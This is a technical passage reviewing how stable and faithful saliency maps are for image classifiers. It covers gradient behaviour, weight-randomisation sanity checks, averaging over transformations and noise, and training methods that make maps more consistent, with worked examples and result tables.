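The largest gap in the published tests is occlusion. Three of the studies hid the pixels or regions that a saliency map ranked highest and recorded the effect on the prediction. None hid a region that the map marked as unimportant and then computed a new map, so they did not measure how stable a map is when something irrelevant blocks part of the image.

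## When the prediction holds and the map does not, and the reverse

In most published results, the prediction barely changed but the map changed a great deal. Whether this is a fault in the map depends on what caused the change. It can be just as bad when the prediction changes and the map stays the same, although that result passes a test that measures only stability.

| | Map behaves as expected | Map changes |
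|---|---|---|
| **Prediction holds** | The desired result, but a method that ignores the classifier would also produce it. | The cause may be the test, the explanation method or the classifier. |
| **Prediction changes** | The method may ignore the classifier, or the classifier may interpret the same region differently. | Often the desired result, but a method that returns random noise would also produce it. |

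Neither desired result proves that a map is faithful. Jiao and colleagues point out that two maps can agree even though the classifier used different evidence for each image, because an unfaithful method may miss the difference.

### Why a map can change while the prediction holds

The test itself can cause the change in the saliency map. Interpolation damages fine-grained maps, and a rank correlation can fall just because pixels with attributions near zero have swapped ranks. It helps to look at a few pairs of maps before concluding that the saliency method or the classifier caused the change.

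If the classifier treats the original and altered images the same way but the map changes, the explanation method is at fault. Gradient SHAP failed this way on a network that was exactly invariant to shifts. With an ordinary classifier, the tester knows only that the two predicted probabilities are close, so the classifier itself may have caused the map to change.

One possibility is a classifier whose output is nearly flat but whose gradient is not. Take a classifier with a single input between 0 and 1 and the score

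$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x).$$

The sine term never moves the score more than 0.01 away from the straight line $f(x) = x$, so it would be hard to see on a graph. The slope is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(200x),$$

which runs from −1 to 3, because differentiating multiplies the wobble's height of 0.01 by its frequency of 200. At $x = 0$ the slope is 3, and at $x = 0.0157$ it is −1. These two inputs are only four grey levels apart on a scale from 0 to 255, and their scores differ by 0.0157. A gradient map would mark the pixel as strong evidence for the class in one image and as evidence against it in the other.

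With many pixels, the wobble can ruin a similarity score. Suppose that the score of a greyscale image is the sum of $f$ over its 224 × 224 pixels, whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The total is then about 25,000. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, or about five grey levels, typically changes this total by about 5. But the Pearson correlation between the old and new gradient maps is approximately

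$$r = e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2},$$

which is 0.14 for σ = 0.01 and practically zero for σ = 0.02.

The gradient is correct for both images, because it measures the effect of a very small change in a pixel, and that effect has reversed. But a doctor looking at a heatmap usually wants to know which part of the scan produced the score, and a slope that holds over only a few grey levels is a poor answer to that question. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives each pixel $f(x) - f(0)$, which is always within 0.01 of $x$. Replacing the pixel with black and recording the drop gives the same number, so both maps would be stable here.

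Real networks don't contain this sine wave, but the gradient of a ReLU network can jump while its output stays continuous.

A classifier can also reach the same answer from different evidence. Suppose its score for "dog" is the larger of two values, 0.90 for the head and 0.89 for the legs. A slight rotation lowers the head's value to 0.87 and leaves the legs' value unchanged. The score falls only to 0.89, but the whole gradient moves from the head to the legs. The maps before and after the rotation may not overlap at all, even though both are correct.

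Jiao and colleagues, who warn of such switches, used a search that tests sets of image regions to build one that supports the prediction. They then measured how well the chosen regions overlapped before and after a horizontal flip. The overlap score for their baseline vision transformer was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Interpolation doesn't explain the low score, because a flip needs none, and neither does a steep gradient, because the search uses the classifier's outputs instead of its gradients.

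A changed map doesn't prove that the classifier is using different evidence, even when the prediction holds. If several sets of regions are each sufficient for the prediction, the search may find a different set each time. The score also penalises large regions, and on ImageNet the regions found for the baseline transformer covered 55% of the image on average.

An unstable map may be accurate if the classifier's gradient is steep or if the classifier relies on different evidence after the image is changed. A method that smoothed over the difference between the maps would score better on the test but give the user less information about the classifier.

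### Networks that are almost invariant

The sine example also shows why the theorem about rotated gradients is so fragile. The theorem assumed that a rotation $R$ leaves the score exactly unchanged. Suppose instead that it changes the score by a small amount $\varepsilon(x)$, so that $f(Rx) = f(x) + \varepsilon(x)$. Differentiating both sides and multiplying by $R$, which must again be orthogonal, gives

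$$\nabla f(Rx) = R\,\nabla f(x) + R\,\nabla\varepsilon(x).$$

The last term is the departure from equivariance. It depends on the slope of $\varepsilon$, not its size, and a function that never exceeds 0.01 can have a slope of 2. So even when the predictions are almost perfectly invariant, the gradient may be far from equivariant.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR100 and STL10, two collections of small photographs. They used a version designed to favour invariance to rotations and mirror images but free to lose some of it while learning. The predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradient lost its equivariance.

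The rotations included turns of 45 degrees, which need interpolation. Interpolation alone can't easily explain the decline, since the test used the same rotations throughout training. It could still have contributed if training made the gradient maps more fine-grained.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using whole-pixel shifts that wrap around at the edges. They began with a network that was exactly invariant to these shifts because its last step pooled the features from all positions. They then replaced that step with one that keeps the positions separate, and trained the new network on randomly shifted pictures of clothing. It learned to be almost invariant, but its saliency maps followed the shifts significantly less well than the original network's. They found the same with electrocardiograms, which record a heartbeat over time.

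Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore warn against assuming a linear relationship between a model's invariance and the equivariance of its maps. A method that does well on an exactly invariant network may do badly on a nearly invariant one. They present this as a risk, since some methods may do well on both.

A robustness ratio of 1 means that the map and the prediction deteriorate at the same rate. The mathematics does not require this of a gradient map, so 1 is not necessarily the right target. A low ratio shows that the map changed more than the prediction, but not whether it should have.

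### When the prediction changes and the map does not

A map that stays the same after the prediction changes can also be correct, because it shows only where the evidence is. If fading light changes the prediction from "husky" to "wolf", the classifier may have relied on the animal's face both times. The map may also stay the same because the tester computed it for "husky" both times, while the evidence for "wolf" grew somewhere else.

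The worry is that the map depends too little on the classifier. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, designed to mislead the network, and VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution stayed almost the same.

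The gradient map doesn't earn much credit for changing, because gradient maps often change when the prediction holds as well. The near-constant maps tell us more, because Nie and colleagues have a theory that predicts them. They start with a small convolutional network whose weights are random. Let $y$ be one patch of the image and $w$ one of the network's filters, with weights drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation $c$. Guided Backpropagation keeps a filter only if it responded positively to the patch. On average, the filters that pass this condition point in the direction of the patch itself:

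$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula is true because positive and negative weights cancel in every direction perpendicular to $y$, while along $y$ only the positive ones remain.

Guided Backpropagation also discards negative signals on their way back from the class score, so every remaining filter enters the sum with a positive weight. Adding up many filters reproduces the patch, and adding up the patches approximately reproduces the image, whichever class the tester chose. An ordinary gradient keeps the negative signals, which in a random network cancel the positive ones on average and leave only noise.

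A trained network's filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the method redraws only part of the image. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between them was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution.

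Sixt (2020) reports that a variant of LRP is similarly insensitive to the class. On VGG-16, the map for a photograph of a cat and a dog changed little when the class being explained was switched from one to the other.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A tester can check how much a map depends on what the classifier has learned by replacing the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the cascading version, they randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. If the map stays much the same, it can't depend much on the lost weights and is of no use for debugging them.

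The largest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 stages. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. According to a correction on the project's code page, *sanity checks saliency*, Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers does distort its map. This fits the theory of partial image recovery, in which the convolutional filters determine which patches of the image remain in the map.

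With Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute attributions stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the image, or by its difference from the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map whatever the gradient is. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, input times gradient gives every black pixel an attribution of zero for any network.

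Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit in the image, which would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions without using a trained model, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

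### Objections to the weight check

Binder (2022) objects to using the cascading check as a measure of quality. Maps of random noise easily score high, because two noise patterns do not resemble each other. The check therefore favours methods that produce noisy maps, and gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy. Guided Backpropagation and LRP score poorly on it, yet clearly outperform several gradient methods in tests that cover parts of the image. Those test results also call for caution, because in the barley grain study Guided Backpropagation did very well or very badly on pixel flipping depending on how the researchers pooled the colour channels.

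The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment on images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to classify the shape, another to classify the digit, and a third had random weights. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of the random network, so both methods passed. One likely reason the earlier result differed is that an ordinary photograph often has only one prominent object, so a map of the relevant parts looks much like a map of everything visible.

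This seems to contradict the theory that Guided Backpropagation only redraws the image, but the two can be reconciled if a network trained only on digits develops few filters that respond to the other object. The map would then depend on what the network has learned to detect, but still not on which class the tester asks about.

Daroya and colleagues question whether anyone can reliably predict how a map should change after someone overwrites part of a network by hand, so they use copies of the network saved during ordinary training. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the maps from these copies became more similar to the final map as the copies became more accurate. For Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to the image, they found no significant relationship.

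Despite these objections, failing the check is still informative. A map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised is unsuitable for finding out what the classifier has learned, but a map that changes may still be noise. Stability tests detect noise but give a constant map a good score. Using both tests rules out constant maps and pure noise, though not every bad method. For example, the software could draw a bright patch at a position computed from the network's weights. This map would pass the weight check and stay perfectly stable under noise and colour changes.

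### Whether to demand robustness from the explanation

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues argued that most stability tests count a classifier's faults against the explanation method. A classifier may treat two similar-looking images quite differently, so they compare maps only between images to which the classifier gives similar raw scores.

As evidence, they cite an earlier sensitivity score. Its ranking of the methods depended on how well the network was trained, while the ranking from their own score did not. On chest X-rays, the earlier score ranked Guided Backpropagation third for a network with 94.5% accuracy and last for one with 76.5%. On CIFAR10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the better network and fourth for the worse one.

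They also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were less robust but had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. If there is, choosing a method for its robustness would tend to mean choosing a less faithful one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar give the best reason for demanding robustness. If a network treats two images identically, an explanation that distinguishes between them must describe something other than how the output depends on the image, so a faithful explanation has to be robust. Robustness also matters in practice, because a radiologist who sees different highlights on two nearly identical scans can't easily act on either, even if each is correct for its own scan.

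Both arguments have a gap. Crabbé and van der Schaar's reasoning needs exact invariance, and their own experiments show how quickly the conclusion can fail without it. Kiourti and colleagues want a measure that depends only on the method, but similar raw scores don't guarantee similar reasoning. In the example with the dog's head and legs, the score changed by only 0.01 while the gradient moved completely. Their measure would penalise the method for that change, although the classifier caused it. Restricting the comparison to similar scores reduces the classifier's influence without removing it.

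Daroya and colleagues find that consistency and sensitivity, the two halves of their COSE score, often conflict. A method that highlights large areas produces maps that stay stable under harmless changes but also respond too little to important ones.

Requiring an explanation to be robust seems reasonable only when there is separate evidence that the classifier used the same parts of both images. Without that evidence, a low stability score is a reason to investigate, and anyone who has to rely on the map in the meantime should treat it with caution, whatever the cause.

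### Diagnosing a single case

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Rotating the photograph by 10 degrees lowers the probability only to 0.88, but the gradient map shifts from the dog's head to the grass, and the correlation between the aligned maps is 0.25. The tester can narrow down the cause in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

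Controls can help show why a map changed. If rotating the original map by 10 degrees and back lowers its correlation with the unrotated map to 0.30, interpolation accounts for most of the loss, and the tester should repeat the test with a mirror image. If the correlation is 0.90, interpolation of the map isn't the main cause. If a gradient map differs between two runs on the unaltered photograph, that points to a mistake in the code or random steps inside the network. If the highlight is on the grass after the tester rotates the photograph forward and back, the slight blur from the rotations moved it there, not the change in orientation.

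**A second method can help if it works differently.** Input times gradient would be a poor choice because it contains the same gradient. An occlusion map is more independent because it depends on measured changes in the output, and it can be compared with the gradient map on the same coarse grid. If the occlusion map also moves from the head to the grass, the classifier is probably using different evidence. If it stays on the head, the gradient may be steep and variable, like the slope in the sine example.

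The tester can check this by changing the image slightly in the direction of the gradient and comparing the actual change in the score with the change the gradient predicts. In the sine example, the slope at 0 predicts a rise of 0.003 for a step of 0.001, which is almost exactly right. For a step of 0.03, it predicts a rise of 0.09, but the actual rise is only 0.027. A gradient this inaccurate for moderate steps is a poor guide to which regions matter, even though it is the correct slope.

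The occlusion test covers each highlighted region in both images with a patch. The patch has to turn with the photograph so that it covers the same part of the scene. The table shows four possible results. Each figure is the fall in probability when the region is covered, minus the average fall for random patches of the same size.

| Head, upright | Head, rotated | Grass, upright | Grass, rotated | What it implies |
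|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The classifier relied on the head both times, so the new map is misleading about the evidence. |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 | The classifier switched from the head to the grass, and both maps are right. |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | The classifier used both regions both times, and each map shows only one of them. |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Either region may be enough without the other, or neither matters. |

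For the last row, the next test is to cover the head and the grass together. If the probability then falls sharply, the regions are redundant and the change in the map may be justified. If it still barely falls, neither map has located the evidence. All of this assumes that the results hold for at least two fill values. The first and second rows also need different repairs. A switch to the grass is a fault in the classifier, and replacing the explanation method would only hide it. Repeating the step on a hundred photographs and counting how many fall in each row shows which problem is more common.

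Randomising the classifier's weights is a useful check on both explanation methods, especially whichever looked more stable. If the tester had chosen Guided Backpropagation as the second method, its map would probably have turned with the photograph and made the gradient map seem at fault. If the Guided Backpropagation map also stays the same when the top layers are randomised, its stability is little evidence of why the classifier chose "dog". The gradient map will most likely change with the weights, but that wouldn't show it is accurate, since noise would change too. The tester would have to rely on what happened when the head and the grass were covered.

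## Making maps more stable, and when that misleads

A tester who knows why a map is unstable can change either the explanation method or the classifier. Averaging several maps changes the method without affecting the classifier's predictions. If the tester instead trains the classifier differently, they have to compute and test its maps again.

### Averaging over transformed copies

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that any explanation method becomes invariant if we average its explanations over a whole group of transformations:

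$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R\in\mathcal{G}} e(Rx)$$

When an explanation is averaged over the full set of transformations, transforming the image beforehand only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average stays the same. In a test on concept explanations for a clothing classifier that was invariant to 100 wrap-around shifts, the invariance score rose steadily as more shifts were averaged and was perfect once all 100 were included.

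A saliency map needs a different average, because it should turn with the image. Take a 2 × 2 map whose one bright pixel follows the image through the four quarter turns. The formula above would give every pixel ¼ and lose the location. Each map has to be turned back before averaging:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R\in\mathcal{G}} R^{-1} e(Rx)$$

To see that this average is equivariant, turn the image by any $Q$ in the group and write $S = RQ$, so that $R^{-1} = QS^{-1}$. As $R$ runs through the group, $S$ also takes each value once, which gives

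$$\bar e(Qx) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R} R^{-1} e(RQx) = Q\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{S} S^{-1} e(Sx) = Q\,\bar e(x).$$

The proof requires that every transformation can be undone exactly and that any two combine into another member of the group. Quarter turns and mirror images meet both conditions, but rotations of up to 18 degrees meet neither, because interpolation loses detail and two turns of 18 degrees make 36, which is outside the range. If we average maps over 13 angles, from −18 to 18 degrees in steps of 3, and then turn the photograph by 18 degrees, the old and new averages share only 7 of their 13 orientations. The averaged map will probably be steadier than a single one, but not exactly equivariant.

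Averaging over quarter turns takes four maps, or eight with mirror images. If one Integrated Gradients map takes 50 gradient computations, the average of eight takes 400. For large groups of transformations, Crabbé and van der Schaar advise sampling at random and adding more samples until the explanation is stable enough.

The proof holds even if the classifier is not invariant, so averaging can mislead. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its head in a photograph and by the grass in the mirror image. Averaging gives the head and the grass half the importance each in both images. The averaged map has a perfect equivariance score but is wrong for both images. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore say that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model is invariant.

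For gradient maps, we can say exactly what the average describes. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the class score averaged over the same transformed copies. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R\in\mathcal{G}} R^\top \nabla f(Rx),$$

and for quarter turns and mirror images $R^\top$ is the same as $R^{-1}$. The averaged map is therefore the correct gradient of the averaged score. A clinic that averages its class scores over the same copies can show this map with a clear conscience. A clinic that runs the classifier once per scan would be showing the map of a classifier it doesn't use.

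### Averaging over noise and over methods

*SmoothGrad* can be read in the same way, since the average of the gradients over noisy copies estimates the gradient of the average score. In the earlier example of a score with a fine sine ripple, the slope ran from −1 to 3. Averaging over Gaussian noise turns it into

$$1 + 2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x),$$

which stays within 0.001 of 1 for σ = 0.02. This is averaging at its best, because the ripple was far too small to matter to the score.

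With a real network, we usually don't know whether the fluctuations are that harmless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to maps of influential training images, averaging over about 50 copies with added noise of 5–20% of the pixel range. It leaves open whether the noise this removes from the maps encodes real features of the model or is a limitation of the method.

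Adding more noise doesn't always improve a saliency map. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues widened SmoothGrad's radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the output, fell at first and then rose. Someone who chose the radius by stability alone would have picked the widest one, even though a smaller radius had lower infidelity.

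*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) replaces the plain average of attributions from noisy copies with a statistical test on them. This slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on standard measures but raised it considerably on "robust" measures that the paper proposes. The second result is weaker evidence because the new measures and the new method are based on the same idea of a good map.

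One can also average the maps of different methods. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proves that the average does at least as well as the typical single method, and reports that it beat each individual method on a hundred samples. But *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) found that, on tabular data, the robustness of the combined explanation lay within the range of its components, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) also found that it behaved like an average. If so, combining methods protects against picking the worst one but can't beat the best.

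*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) averages several attribution methods, choosing the weights to minimise sensitivity directly. The average was less sensitive than any of the individual methods, as one would hope when the weights are fitted to that score. But if one of the methods always returned the same map, minimising sensitivity would give that method all the weight. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns of the same risk but also cites a proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness under some assumptions, so stability and faithfulness don't always conflict.

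### Training with augmented images

Tětková and Hansen found that wider data augmentation, which makes predictions more robust, made a negligible difference to the robustness of maps under brightness changes for every explanation method they tested. They compared two ResNet50s, one trained with only random crops, horizontal flips and random erasing, and the other with a much wider range of changes. They computed robustness ratios for the images each network classified correctly, 385 for the first and 391 for the second.

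This result is disappointing but limited. Both networks had some augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without any. The ratio can also stay the same when maps become more stable, for example if the stability scores of the map and the prediction both rise by 10%.

Measurements inside a network look more promising. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared a layer's activations for an image and a transformed copy. Their equivariance score is high if a linear formula can recover one set of activations from the other. Their invariance score also requires the spatial patterns to stay aligned. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without augmentation by small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmentation raised invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers.

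Some of the gain in invariance may come from variation between training runs, because another experiment in the same paper gives about 0.34 for a ResNet-18 under standard training. The test also used the same kinds of changes as the augmentation.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues measured activations under geometric changes, while Tětková and Hansen measured maps under brightness changes. A clothing classifier that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained on shifted images suggests how both results could hold in one network. Its predictions became almost invariant to shifts, but its maps did not follow the shifts nearly as well. Augmentation trains the network to give the right outputs for the training images, but does little to constrain how steeply the outputs change between those images.

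### Training the maps to follow the image

A more direct approach is to penalise the network during training whenever its map fails to follow the transformation. Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth (2022), in *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation*, process each image together with a transformed copy $T(x)$, turn the copy's gradient map back and add the distance between the two maps to the loss:

$$L_{\text{sal}} = \big\lVert e(x) - T^{-1}e(T(x)) \big\rVert$$

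The penalty was meant to raise accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on house numbers and CIFAR-10, accuracy rose in 13 of 18 comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.4% with random rotation but lowered it from 76.3% to 75.3% with vertical mirroring. Overall, the penalty did little harm to accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

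*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (Wang and Wang, 2021) builds the map into the classifier instead. The network extracts features $z$ from the image and generates a prototype $w_i$, an array of the same size as $z$, for each class $i$. The class score is $w_i^\top z$, and the map consists of the elementwise products $w_i \odot z$, enlarged to the size of the image. The attributions therefore add up exactly to the score. The network is also trained on transformed images, with a loss that moves each prototype, after the transformation is reversed, closer to the features of real images of its class.

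The exact sum is an advantage over post-hoc methods, but it holds for the extracted features, not the pixels. Each feature may depend on a large part of the image, so enlarging the map doesn't show precisely which pixels mattered. The method also doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use. Tětková and Hansen object to the resources needed to build such a model.

Because gradient-based maps can agree even when the classifier's evidence has changed, Jiao and colleagues proposed in July 2026 to align the results of a region search instead. Their method fine-tunes a trained classifier as follows:

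1. Divide the image into 16 regions and add them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a score $\Psi$. The score rewards regions that support the prediction by themselves and whose removal weakens it.
2. Stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.
3. Transform the image, and penalise the classifier at each step unless the corresponding region beats all remaining candidates.

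If $q_i(r)$ is the score $\Psi$ after adding region $r$ at step $i$, $r_i^*$ is the region that should win, and $\delta$ is a margin, each comparison adds

$$\max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

to the penalty, which is then averaged over all comparisons. A second term penalises the classifier if the corresponding regions don't reach the probability of 0.7 plus the margin. The penalty applies only to images that the classifier gets right with high confidence and whose selected regions are compact.

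The table shows their results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes. GC and CGC are earlier training methods that align gradient-based maps.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
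| Jiao and colleagues | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23. Predictions on transformed images also improved slightly. On the full ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated images rose from 67.65% to 68.34%. A ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell by 0.16 points under rotation but rose by about 0.8 points under affine warping and scaling. Fine-tuning took 5.4 hours per epoch on one graphics processor, about twice as long as without the penalty.

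Jiao and colleagues' method doubled stability with almost no loss of accuracy, but the measure favours their method because they compute stability, insertion and deletion with the same kind of region search that they train on. When they used a gradient-based method to check whether the maps pointed at the object, the gains for ViT-B/16 largely disappeared. One localisation score rose from 0.740 to 0.750 and the other fell from 0.866 to 0.864. Gupta and colleagues also found that region searches of this type perform worse on images from a new source.

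The stability score also depends on how large the regions are. It is the intersection over union of the regions before and after a flip, multiplied by a penalty if together they cover more than two thirds of the image. The baseline's regions averaged 55% of the image, and two regions of that size placed at random would score about 0.08. For what appears to be the same fine-tuned model, the paper gives average areas of 24%, 31% and 37% in different places, and random regions of those sizes would score about 0.14, 0.18 and 0.23. Smaller regions could therefore account for a good part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27. This calculation is rough because it uses average areas and real regions aren't placed at random. Measuring the chance level on unrelated images would show how much of the rise comes from region size.

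### Smoothing the network

Maps also become steadier if the network's slope changes more gradually. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound for a network with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so its curvature has no finite bound. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, rounds off the corner and has a curvature of at most $\beta/4$. Halving $\beta$ halves this bound but makes softplus approximate the ReLU less closely.

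*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports that lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps after they had been deliberately distorted. This protected the maps about as well as SmoothGrad but took one forward and backward pass, where SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. However, if the deployed network keeps its ReLUs, the map again describes a slightly different classifier. Another option is to penalise curvature during training, which made maps more resistant to deliberate manipulation in studies cited by Crabbé and van der Schaar.

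*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also tests adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered slightly to raise its error. One version adds a block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. The table gives accuracy, then relative output stability for gradient maps (lower is better).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
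| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9% / 11.03 | 79.9% / 13.12 | 80.3% / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 2.33 | 80.5% / 2.55 | 80.8% / 2.54 |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes) | 96.3% / 2.74 | 70.8% / 2.88 | 66.6% / 2.77 |

Blurring improves on plain adversarial training, but ordinary training has the best stability in every row and by far the best accuracy. The same holds for the stability of Integrated Gradients. But under Gaussian noise, adversarial training did better on SSIM, and blurring improved it further. The rankings may differ because adversarial training makes the class scores move less. That shrinks the divisor in relative output stability, so the result can get worse even if the maps change no more than before.

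In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. That is useful if the maps are for display, but people's ratings can't establish what the classifier used. A loss of up to 30 points of accuracy is also a lot to accept for tidier maps.

### Checking a gain in stability

The main danger of averaging is that it hides a real change in the classifier's evidence. In the dog example, a second classifier might use the head and the grass equally in both images. Its averaged map would be identical to that of the classifier that switches. The variance across the separate maps tells them apart:

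| Classifier | Map of the original (head, grass) | Map of the mirror image, flipped back | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from head to grass | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| Uses both each time | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) gives the corresponding formula for noisy copies, known as VarGrad, which subtracts the square of the average map from the average of the squared maps. VarGrad needs no extra runs of the network, because SmoothGrad has already computed the maps. A high variance shows that the maps differ, but the tester still has to cover the regions in question to find out whether the classifier or the saliency method is responsible.

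Training on a stability score has a different weakness. A network could learn a tiny ripple that makes its gradient map look consistent, just as a tiny ripple can ruin a gradient map without affecting the predictions. Nothing in $L_{\text{sal}}$ prevents this. An ablation by Jiao and colleagues shows that stability can improve with little gain in faithfulness. When they trained with only the part of $\Psi$ that rewards confident predictions, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.25, while insertion rose only from 0.450 to 0.462.

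Training for consistency can also make a classifier rely consistently on bad evidence. The penalty uses the regions found in the original image as its target, so if the classifier recognises an upright dog by the grass, it learns to use the grass after a flip as well.

Several checks guard against these failures. The tester should measure stability under a change that wasn't used in the averaging or training, and with an explanation method that the training didn't use. A map averaged over quarter turns will always pass a test with quarter turns, so showing a real improvement requires a different change, such as a small rotation or noise. The tester should also run faithfulness tests on the deployed classifier, include the original method for comparison, and check that randomising the weights still changes the map. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) recommends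 weighing faithfulness and robustness explicitly for each task, which requires reporting both.

Averaging is reasonable when covering patches of the image shows that the classifier used the same region each time and the separate maps only scatter around it. If the test shows that the classifier switched from the head to the grass, it is better to leave the map unstable so that the developer sees the fault. It is also better to leave it unstable when the cause is unknown and someone is about to act on the map. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* sorts cases into robust, uncertain and non-robust instead of trying to stabilise them all, and the last two groups were a considerable share of its data. A hospital could similarly show the radiologist both maps with a warning that they differ.
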